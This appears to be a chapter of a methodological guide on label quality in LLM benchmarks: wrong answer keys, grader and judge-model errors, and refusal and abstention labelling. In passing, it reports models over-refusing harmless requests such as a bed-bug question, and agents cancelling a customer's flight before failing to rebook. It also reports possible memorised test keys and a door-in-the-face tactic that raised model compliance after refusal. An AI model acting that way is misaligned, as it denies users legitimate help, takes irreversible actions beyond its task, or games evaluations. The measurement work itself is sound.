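In the early stages, when several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues also preferred one that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. This helps keep the benchmark difficult, but a question with a wrong answer key looks like a hard question because nearly every model "fails" it.

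Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong and that three models each get 22.2% of the other questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three fail 0.222³, or 1.1%, of the questions with good keys, but they fail nearly all of those with wrong keys. Of the questions that all three fail,

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.011) ≈ 74%

have a wrong key. Real models tend to fail the same questions, which lowers the figure. If the three always failed together it would be 12%, still four times the original rate. An evaluator who wants a harder suite should therefore check the keys after selecting for difficulty, as Haas and colleagues mostly did, or select by a property that doesn't depend on the key, such as the number of steps in a problem.

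### Finding suspect keys with item response theory

With results from many models, an evaluator can do better than count failures. On a hard question with a good key, stronger models succeed more often than weaker ones. On a question with a wrong key the pattern tends to reverse, because the stronger models agree on the true answer and so miss the key. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, gives a way to measure this. Land and Bikel use a version in which a model of ability θ matches the key with probability

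P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply success changes with ability. The value c is the success rate of a very weak model, and d is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one. On a four-option question with c = 0.25, a = 2, b = 0 and d = 1, a weak model (θ = −1) succeeds 34% of the time and a strong one (θ = 1) 91%. If d is 0 instead, the weak model succeeds 22% of the time and the strong one 3%.

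Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks:

1. They recorded whether each model's answer matched the key on each question.
2. They estimated every model's ability from the questions on which success broadly followed the models' overall ranking.
3. For each question, they fitted the curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0.
4. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

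The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the other 18,290. At those rates, it caught about 710 bad questions and missed about 550. Since it missed more than 40% of the bad questions, an evaluator shouldn't treat an unflagged key as a checked one.

The 81% also calls for some caution. Another language model, GPT-5.4, made the judgements because reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical. And 842 of the 874 flags were in benchmarks that mostly involve choosing the best of several responses, so the figure may not hold for factual or mathematical questions. Land and Bikel also warn that a sound question can show the same pattern when strong models all choose a plausible wrong option. They recommend using the flags to queue items for human review, not to relabel them automatically.

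The method needs a large panel of models. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with a wrong key fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven. A simpler ranking, by how often the ten strongest models missed the key, reached 89% with the full panel and 75% with seven models, when all seven are counted. An evaluator with results from only a handful of models can use this simple count without losing accuracy. The count also covers questions that every model gets wrong, which Land and Bikel had to leave out of the fit and inspect separately. Most of the 27 they found had a wrong key.

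### Reviewing every failure and a sample of successes

For a suite of 2,000 questions, people can review every recorded failure. The hypothetical model has 442 if 3% of the keys are wrong, which is perhaps a week's work for one person if the questions are short. A sound procedure would be:

1. A reviewer solves the question before seeing the key or the model's answer.
2. The reviewer compares the two solutions and checks that the question contains everything needed to reach one answer.
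3. If the key is wrong, the reviewer corrects it. If the question is defective, the reviewer makes the smallest repair that gives it one answer, or removes it.
4. If both are sound, the reviewer decides whether the model or the grader made the mistake.
5. A second reviewer does the same independently, and a third settles any disagreement.
6. The evaluator marks all responses again with the corrected keys, including those that used to count as successes.

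The order of the first two steps matters because a reviewer who has already seen an answer may simply find it convincing. In its SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had engineers form their own judgement before they read the automated analysis. The physicists who reviewed the 152 rejected answers could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced some verdicts. For the last step, Xiao and Cai note that an evaluator can re-mark the old responses after correcting a key, but needs new responses after changing a question.

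Reviewing only failures leaves a bias, because it can turn recorded failures into successes but rarely the reverse. One question in the benchmark JudgeBench asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but the answer key, inherited from an earlier benchmark, gives 198.7. A response of 198.7 therefore counts as correct, and reviewing failures would not reveal the error. Models that have seen the keys in training are more likely to match a wrong key. Land and Bikel found that one model built to score other models' responses agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on such comparison tasks, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider leaked test data one possible explanation.

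The evaluator should therefore also review a random sample of the successes. The hypothetical suite has 1,358 recorded successes. If reviewers check 200 of them and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1.5% of the recorded successes are actually failures, which still allows for up to 20 missed failures.

Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate the rate of wrong keys in the whole suite. Suppose they find 54 wrong keys among the 442 failures and 2 among the 200 successes sampled from 1,358. The estimated total is 54 + (2/200) × 1,358, or about 68 wrong keys in 1,800 questions. That is a rate of 3.8%, compared with 12% among the failures alone.

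## Marking answers right or wrong

Even with an accurate answer key, a grader can mark a correct answer wrong or an incorrect one right. The common graders are exact matching, parsers that extract the answer before comparing it, word-overlap scores, test programs and judge models. They make different mistakes, so the choice of grader affects which labels are wrong as well as how many.

The table shows how three simple graders would mark five responses to the question of how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had. The key is "24 episodes", so only the last response is wrong.

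| Response | Exact match | Parser that takes the last number | ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "24 episodes" | Correct | Correct | Correct (1.00) |
| "24" | Wrong | Correct | Correct (0.67) |
| "Season 14 of the popular medical drama had 24 episodes in total" | Wrong | Correct | Wrong (0.29) |
| "There were 24 in season 14" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (0.25) |
| "23 episodes" | Wrong | Wrong | Correct (0.50) |

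### Exact match and answer parsers

Exact match checks whether the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer, often ignoring capitals and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects any correct answer with unexpected wording. It suits multiple-choice questions, although even there a model may write out the text of an option instead of its letter. *General-Reasoner* (2025) ran a rule-based grader on 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct, and the grader accepted only 22.2%. It performed worst on lists and free text.

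A parser for mathematics extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard notation, and tests whether it equals the key. The test may compare strings, numbers within a tolerance, or algebraic expressions. It can reject a correct answer because of a small difference in notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists a response of "f(x)=2x" that was marked wrong because the key had spaces, and an interval that was marked wrong because the key had a plus sign before the infinity symbol.

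Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four parsers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. The best parser accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. The two lowest scores came from two settings of the same software library, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the cases. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the mistaken rejections. An evaluator can prevent most of these by removing stray spaces and full stops before comparing answers, and can find others by running the same test on the suite's own answer key.

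Models don't produce such rewrites at equal rates, so Xin's figures don't show how many labels a real suite would lose. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three parsers on real responses to maths problems, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. More than 99% of the answers the parsers accepted were correct, but on average the parsers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. That share fell to 78% on the hardest of four problem sets. It also fell as the answering models got stronger, because strong models solve problems whose answers are complicated to write.

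In the hypothetical suite, a parser that rejected 14% of correct answers would mark 196 of the 1,400 correct answers as failures. Together with the 400 real errors, that would make the false-failure share (α) 33%. For the stronger model, which makes only 45 real errors, α would be 85%.

Parsers can also accept wrong numbers. One of Xin's four parsers treated numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 but accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. A safer design requires whole numbers to match exactly unless the key gives a range, as the keys in SimpleQA Verified do. Xin's parser also returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs. Software that counts a crash as a rejection would turn these into false failures, which would break the specimen definition's rule on grader failures.

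### Word overlap

ROUGE-L is a score that researchers developed for comparing summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the response and the key, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the score is

2L / (words in the response + words in the key)

An evaluator marks an answer right if its score passes a cut-off, often 0.3. If the key is a single word, a correct answer of n words scores at most 2 / (n + 1), so at that cut-off every answer of six or more words is marked wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a 12-word sentence stating that *Pride and Prejudice* appeared in 1813, which scores 0.15 against the key "1813". This penalty for length was the most common kind of error in that study.

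ROUGE can also mark a wrong answer right when it shares most of its words with the key, as "23 episodes" does. Newer similarity scores don't solve the problem. *The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE with four alternatives, including BERTScore, which compares vectors that a language model computes for the words. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE had the highest AUROC against the judge's labels for both models. With example answers, one alternative, UniEval, scored slightly higher than ROUGE for Llama (0.933 against 0.921).

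### Test programs

A test program checks what the code does, regardless of how it is written. It typically errs by accepting wrong code because no test covers the case where the code fails. These mistakes raise the missed-failure share (β).

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders, mostly ones that supply the reward in model training. They report that using about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, lowered measured success rates by up to 19 to 29%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests made errors too.

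Tests that reject good code, as in the `get_annotation` case, may be more common when a language model writes them. Gupta and Joshi cite an attempt to repair weak tests in which 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Tolerances also cause marking errors. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited a program that compares scientific outputs, using 1,200 cases with known answers. The program wrongly accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and wrongly rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. Two of the three it wrongly accepted were circuit values that were off by one unit but within the tolerance. All six it wrongly rejected were identical surfaces divided into a different mesh.

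### Judge models

A judge model reads the question, the answer key and the response, then writes a verdict. It can recognise paraphrases and ignore harmless extra words, so it handles open questions much better than string rules. It errs more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. On one set of 500 maths problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One exception, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

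Some judges accept responses with no answer in them. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and o1 accepted 6.0%. The evaluator should therefore label empty and garbled outputs "unusable" before running a judge.

The judge should also have the answer key. Without it, the judge has to solve the problem itself, and a convincing wrong answer can mislead it. The review describes one judge that, without a key, caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Adding judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. A panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

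A judge model's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judge models mark 24 correct and 48 flawed security reports against checklists. A report passed only if it met every item. With six hand-written items, the judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports. With twelve items written by another model, it passed 4.2%, because those items required things the task had not, such as advice on fixing the problem. The judge caught every flaw with either checklist. Switching between three judge models changed the pass rates by only a few points. Without a checklist, one judge passed every report that had missed a finding, because its instructions didn't mention completeness.

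The judge's prompt for the hypothetical suite should therefore contain the label definition, including the rule about specific false details, and little else. The evaluator should also be wary of letting a model improve the prompt. When Asgari and colleagues had a model review the hand-written checklist, the model added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

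Many evaluators combine graders. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, labelled 347,496 responses from six models, using string matching for multiple choice and a judge, GPT-5-nano, for open answers. Huang and colleagues used two stages. A parser marks every answer, and a judge checks only those the parser rejects. Together, the two stages accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the parser alone, and over 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. Two stages are probably the best default for short answers, because the judge can't introduce errors into the many answers the parser has already accepted.

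### How the grader changes a detector's score

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how changing only the grader affects the measured performance of failure predictors. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Each answer received one label from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and another from a judge, GPT-4o-mini. None of the predictors learns from labels, so every answer kept the same failure score under both graders. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open with no example answers in the prompt.

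| Predictor | What it measures | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank | Spread of the activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | Consistency of the activations across sampled answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Variety of meaning across sampled answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
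| Length-normalised entropy | Average improbability across sampled answers | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | Spread of the activations, by another formula | 0.628 | 0.508 |

All six scores fell, and their order changed. Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first, so a team relying on ROUGE would have chosen a worse predictor. Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% fall, but it divides the difference by the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score. The drop in perplexity's margin over chance, from 0.352 to 0.084, may be more informative.

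The two graders often disagreed. ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct, so at least a third of the answers ROUGE marked wrong were correct according to the judge. Adding five short example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap to 20.9% against 35.8%, probably because Mistral then gave shorter answers. Perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.804 to 0.632.

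Changing the grader did not always lower the scores. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The large falls for Mistral may come partly from a shared length bias, since ROUGE penalises long answers and several of these predictors also respond to length.

Three people marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to test which grader was more accurate. They agreed that 40.1% of the answers ROUGE flagged as wrong were wrong (its precision), compared with 73.6% for the judge. Each grader caught 95.7% of the answers that the people marked wrong (its recall). The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations, which is the reverse of the results in its table. The abstract matches the table.

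These percentages don't apply to answers in general, because the team chose cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The sample must also have included cases where they agreed. Otherwise, exactly one of them would have caught each wrong answer, and their recalls would add up to 100%.

### Checking a grader against people

An evaluator needs to know how often the grader flags a wrong answer (its true-positive rate) and how often it flags a correct one (its false-positive rate). "Positive" here means "flagged as a failure", but in many papers on judge models it means "marked correct", so the true-positive rate in those papers is the share of correct answers marked correct. The evaluator estimates both rates by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a random sample of answers.

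Hard cases are also worth checking, but separately from a random sample. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked both kinds for a system that looks for wrong answer keys in benchmarks where models turn questions into database queries. In a random sample of 200 questions from the benchmark BIRD, they found 68 wrong keys (34%). They also checked 109 questions whose keys the benchmark's maintainers had since changed, and all 109 of the old keys were wrong. The combined set of 298 questions contains 166 wrong keys, enough to show which kinds of error the system misses. But its 56% error rate is inflated by the way the 109 questions were chosen, so they used only the random sample to estimate rates.

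Two doctoral students independently reviewed every question and agreed on 86.24% of them, and two professors settled the rest. Reviewers should also not see the grader's verdicts, a rule that *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* followed in a further check of 200 cases. Under the plan in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), the team fixes the grader's prompts, its settings and the sampling procedure before anyone looks at a human label, so nobody can adjust the grader to match the labels used to test it.

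A purely random sample contains few failures. In the hypothetical suite, a random sample of 200 of the 1,800 attempted answers would include about 44 wrong ones. If the grader caught 42 of them, its true-positive rate could be from about 85% to 99%. For the stronger model, the sample would include about five wrong answers, too few to estimate the rate usefully.

The usual remedy is to sample flagged and unflagged answers separately and weight the results. Suppose the grader flags 436 of the 1,800 answers as wrong, and people check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. Each checked answer then stands for 4.36 flagged answers or 13.64 unflagged ones. If people find 13 correct answers among the flagged and 1 wrong answer among the unflagged, the weighted totals are:

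- flagged: 379 wrong and 57 correct
- unflagged: 14 wrong and 1,350 correct

The false-positive rate is therefore 57 / (57 + 1,350), or 4%. Without the weights, it would seem to be 13 / (13 + 99), or 12%. Reviewers who already read every recorded failure to check the keys can note the grader's mistakes at the same time, and each flagged answer then has a weight of 1.

### Cohen's kappa and the rare class

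Two graders who marked answers at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human check in *The Illusion of Progress* is a good worked example. The paper doesn't report the counts, but only one set of whole numbers fits its precision and recall figures.

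| Grader's verdict | People: wrong | People: correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: wrong | 67 | 24 | 91 |
| Judge: correct | 3 | 106 | 109 |
| ROUGE: wrong | 67 | 100 | 167 |
| ROUGE: correct | 3 | 30 | 33 |

The judge and the people agreed on 173 (67 + 106) of the 200 answers, or 86.5%. The judge marked 45.5% of the 200 answers wrong and the people marked 35% wrong, so they would agree on 0.455 × 0.35 + 0.545 × 0.65, or 51.4%, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.865 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514), or 0.72. For ROUGE, the observed agreement is 48.5%, the chance agreement is 40.0% and kappa is 0.14. Both kappas match the values in the paper's "agreement" column, so that column evidently contains kappas.

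Kappa also measures how well people agree with one another. It was 0.80 among the annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* and about 0.73 among those in *SALUS*. Huang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.93 between GPT-4o and people on 1,000 maths answers, which leave less room for interpretation.

Overall agreement is a weak measure of a grader when one class is rare. A grader that marked all of the stronger model's answers correct would agree with the truth 97.5% of the time and catch no failures. A good grader can also produce bad labels for the rare class. The table shows the results of applying a grader with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 4% to both hypothetical models, assuming all the keys are now correct.

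| | Hypothetical model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly wrong answers | 400 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that the grader flags | 380 | 43 |
| Correct answers that the grader flags | 56 | 70 |
| Overall agreement with the truth | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| False-failure share (α) | 12.8% | 62% |

The grader and its error rates are the same in both columns, and overall agreement is nearly the same, but most of the stronger model's recorded failures are false. Kappa is sensitive to this problem, but a reader can't tell from a kappa of 0.53 whether the grader is poor or failures are rare. Reporting the two error rates and α is clearer.

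In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing judges by Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others, while judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B has the higher overall accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. J is the right guide for comparing failure rates between models, because the difference a judge measures is the true difference multiplied by J. It is less suitable for choosing labels to train a probe on, because the judge with the higher J can have a larger share of wrong flags. Here, 68% of the responses that A flags don't break the rule, compared with 59% for B.

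### Correcting the failure rate

When the two error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the total number of failures. The flagged answers consist of the wrong answers that the grader catches and the correct answers that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true-positive rate × true failure rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true failure rate)

Solving for the true failure rate gives

(flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

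Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. In the hypothetical suite, the grader flags 436 of 1,800 answers, or 24.2%. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 4%, the corrected figure is (0.242 − 0.04) / (0.95 − 0.04), or 22.2%, which matches the true count of 400 answers.

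Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected failure rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point. For this grader, the point is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.05), or 44%.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If those rates come from 200 randomly chosen answers, the interval for the hypothetical suite runs from about 18% to 26%. Using only the 200 human labels would give about 16% to 28%. The grader adds some precision, but only because it is accurate. By their analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be about 85% accurate to improve on human marking alone, even with unlimited answers to judge. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of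 two responses people prefer, and none was good enough.

*SALUS* applies the correction. Four language models each write a database query for a question, and 44 rules compare the results with the key. A statistical model combines the rules' votes into labels, and the system uses these to learn which model to trust on each kind of query. It flagged 656 of BIRD's 1,534 keys (42.8%) as suspect. On the random sample, its true-positive rate was 91% and its false-positive rate 11%, so Zhou and colleagues corrected the figure to about 39%, with an interval of 33% to 45%. The sample alone, with 68 wrong keys among 200, would give 34%, with an interval of roughly 27% to 41%. The automatic system therefore barely improved the estimate's precision, though it also supplied a list of suspect keys. For Spider, a similar benchmark, the correction lowered the figure from 31.4% to about 27%.

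The correction assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on the checked answers as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to match points from different peer reviews. It checked this judge on 164 pairs and states the same assumption for its 65,704 pairs. It computed its intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. An evaluator with several answers per question should resample whole questions for the same reason.

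A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. For one judge, Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Since the formula divides by J, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate grows to about 11 points when J is 0.09. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the worse model look better, and the interval excluded the true value. The evaluator should measure the rates separately for each model and not rely on the correction when J is low.

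Correcting the total, even perfectly, doesn't change any individual label. In the hypothetical suite, 56 correct answers would still be labeled "wrong" and 20 wrong answers would still be labeled "correct", and a probe would train on all 76 mistakes. People can find the 56 by reading the 436 answers marked wrong, but to be sure of finding the other 20 they would have to read all 1,364 answers marked correct. If a second grader of a different kind also checks those 1,364, people can read only the ones it rejects, though they will miss any wrong answers that both graders accept.

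## Labelling refusals and abstentions

The graders described so far mark responses that attempt an answer. In the hypothetical suite, someone first has to separate the 1,800 attempts from the 160 responses that decline. Many datasets use a single "refusal" label for this, which merges three questions:

- Did the response decline?
- What reason did it give?
- Should it have declined?

A single label for every declined question groups together cases that differ in why the model declined and whether it should have. For example, a model might wrongly refuse on safety grounds to explain how to "annihilate" bed bugs, but rightly say that it can't know who will win next year's Nobel Prize.

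Each question needs its own ground truth. The evaluator can usually answer the first two from the text of the response. The third depends only on the request, so the evaluator can answer it before running the model.

### Whether the response declined

A response can announce a refusal and then comply. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 16 models to 200 harmful requests and labelled each one by what it actually provided. The specimen definition likewise counts "I can't look this up, but it was 1911" as correct.

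For agents, which act through software tools, the final message isn't enough to label an abstention. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a judge model read the message and also checks the log of tool calls for actions that change something. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported that the rebooking had failed. A judge that read only the message could mistake this for an abstention.

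Labelling instructions need a rule for requests with false premises. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to grant a request after refusing a larger one. Its instructions to judges distinguish asking for information from asking the model to produce something. If a user asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer, "none, the claim is false" counts as an answer, but the same correction counts as a refusal if the user asked for an essay promoting the cure, because the user gets no essay.

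The label also depends on the earlier turns of the conversation. On a set of 60 requests for opinions about institutions, Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing a larger version of the same request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The evaluator should therefore store the whole conversation with each label.

### The stated reason

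Li and colleagues sorted the reasons for declining into four groups. In their data, 70% of the responses that declined appealed to ethics or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Two people coded 100 responses independently and agreed on every reason. A judge model, GPT-5.5, matched their labels on 93.5% of the 77 of those responses that declined.

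These shares come from harmful requests, so a suite of factual questions should produce far more statements of ignorance. Its labels will still need a "none stated" value for replies such as "I can't help with that". The label records only the reason stated in the response, which may not be what caused the model to decline.

The reason for declining matters for a probe because different kinds of declining can be represented differently inside the model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used the mean-difference recipe to find a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, comparing 32 requests from each set with 32 harmless ones. Most of the sets contained requests that a model should decline. They measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma-2-9B,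 the similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and for help with crime, but only 0.13 between those for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests.

A probe trained on safety refusals may be poor at predicting when the model will say it lacks information. Merging the two kinds of response under one label would blend their directions, just as merging wrong and declined responses does.

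### Whether it should have declined

The easiest way to get reliable labels for whether a model should abstain is to build the requests so that the correct label is known in advance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and labels each question in this way. For some maths and science questions, it deletes everything before the final sentence, which leaves questions such as "How many apples are left?" without the information needed to answer them. For current affairs, it compares two dated versions of a question set and marks the questions whose answers changed after the models' training data ended.

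Some questions can still be answered after their context is removed. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one set of web search questions because many of them could be answered without the accompanying text. Someone should read a sample of any questions made this way.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline. The versions differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a record that contradicts another. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always declines scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Three annotators each reviewed 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98 of them well designed.

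A grader that labels whether a model abstained should not be shown whether the model should have abstained. The judge prompt in *AbstentionBench* includes the "should abstain" label, with a warning that it may be unreliable. A judge that relied on this label would record too many abstentions on unanswerable questions and too few on answerable ones. Those errors would correlate with whether the question is answerable, which a probe could learn to detect. Jordan avoids this problem by telling the judges to classify only what the model did, not whether it was right to do it.

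### When a provider's filter blocks the response

Commercial models often run behind separate filters. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models and recorded whether each request was stopped by a filter before or during generation, refused by the model, or blocked by a filter on the finished output. For Claude Opus 5, the first kind of filter stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790, so about half of the apparent refusals came from the filter. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their creators had labelled harmless. The same kind of filter stopped 146 prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, so a comparison of the models' refusal rates that ignored filters would partly measure the filters.

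The provider's software usually reports a block through a stop reason or an error code, and Jordan used these to identify blocks. An evaluator who saves only the text loses that signal and may see only an empty reply. A blocked request has no complete model response, so it belongs in none of the five classes. The evaluator should record it as "blocked", keep the code, and leave it out of the probe's training data. Blocks count as failures if the aim is to predict whether a user will get an answer, but a separate predictor should handle them. An open-weight model running on the evaluator's own machines, as in the hypothetical suite, has no provider filter.

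Filters and refusals can affect the judge as well. In Jordan's study, Gemini's safety filter sometimes returned an empty string instead of a verdict. Jordan retried with shorter excerpts of the response and recorded the verdict as missing if every attempt came back empty. Li and colleagues' judge refused to classify 0.5% of the responses. Verdicts are probably missing most often for the most harmful responses, so dropping those responses would bias the suite. Under the specimen definition, a person reviews them instead.

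### Phrase lists and trained detectors

The simplest refusal detector searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". WildGuard, a more capable open classifier, reads the request and the response and judges whether the response refused. Joad and colleagues tested both on responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. Three of the researchers labelled every response. On the 401 responses where they agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.93) and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time (0.80).

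Over all 450 responses, using the majority's label, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. These figures imply that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses, fewer than random guessing would be expected to match. Its error rate was 10.5% over all responses, but only 3.7% with the disputed ones left out. Responses that people find hard to classify tend to be hard for a detector too, so a test limited to agreed cases leaves out many of the detector's errors. The evaluator should report both error rates.

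The disputed responses included one that asked what kind of food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant, and one that gave pest-control advice after a disclaimer. WildGuard labelled both as refusals. Across all responses, its labels agreed with one annotator's 94.9% of the time and with the other two's 88.0% and 90.0% of the time. Part of its apparent error may therefore come from a broader definition of refusal, which one of the three annotators shared.

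Phrase matching can do much worse than 90% on other material. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a collection of requests and responses used to train language models, for "noncompliance", meaning any response that doesn't deliver the requested content, for whatever reason. Among 450 examples that people also labelled, a widely reused list of thirteen refusal phrases found 4.1% of the noncompliant ones, three small trained classifiers found between 0.4% and 17.0%, and WildGuard found 94.1%. Many of the noncompliant responses were statements that a passage didn't contain the answer, which such phrase lists weren't meant to catch.

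Phrase lists can also distort comparisons between models. On Jordan's prompts, phrase matching made GPT-5 mini look nearly five times as likely to refuse as Claude Opus 5 (32.8% against 7.0%), but the judges found it less than twice as likely (20.9% against 11.5%). Phrase matching overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounted Claude Opus 5's because that model words its refusals conversationally.

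A phrase list built around "I'm sorry" would probably miss many current refusals. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%.

### Partial refusals

Researchers use "partial" in two ways. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked models for prejudiced text about 41 demographic groups. They counted a response as a partial refusal if it did what the user asked but added a disclaimer or an ethical remark. Under Jordan's instructions, a complete answer with a warning is full compliance, and "partial" means that the model gave a narrower or weaker version and held back the core.

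People find partial refusals hard to label, even with a written definition. Two graduate students labelled 500 of Khorramrouz and Levy's responses and agreed on 95.8% of them, but agreement by class was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and only 49% for partial refusals. The overall figure is high because about 86% of the responses were plain refusals.

The automatic labels had the same weakness. Khorramrouz and Levy first used phrases to pick out obvious refusals, then had a language model classify the rest. The resulting labels matched those of the two annotators on about 92% of responses, but this method found only 41.67% of the partial refusals. Missing most of a rare class like this one has little effect on the overall figure, so a report on a refusal detector should give the figure for each class.

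It is better to split the class into two columns, one for how much of the request the response delivered (all, part or none) and one for whether it added a warning. People can usually fill in the second column at a glance, which leaves the difficult judgement for the few responses that deliver only part of the request. Partial responses should be rare in a suite of short factual questions, where a response either gives the requested fact, such as a year, or doesn't. They matter more for tasks with several parts, such as writing a program.

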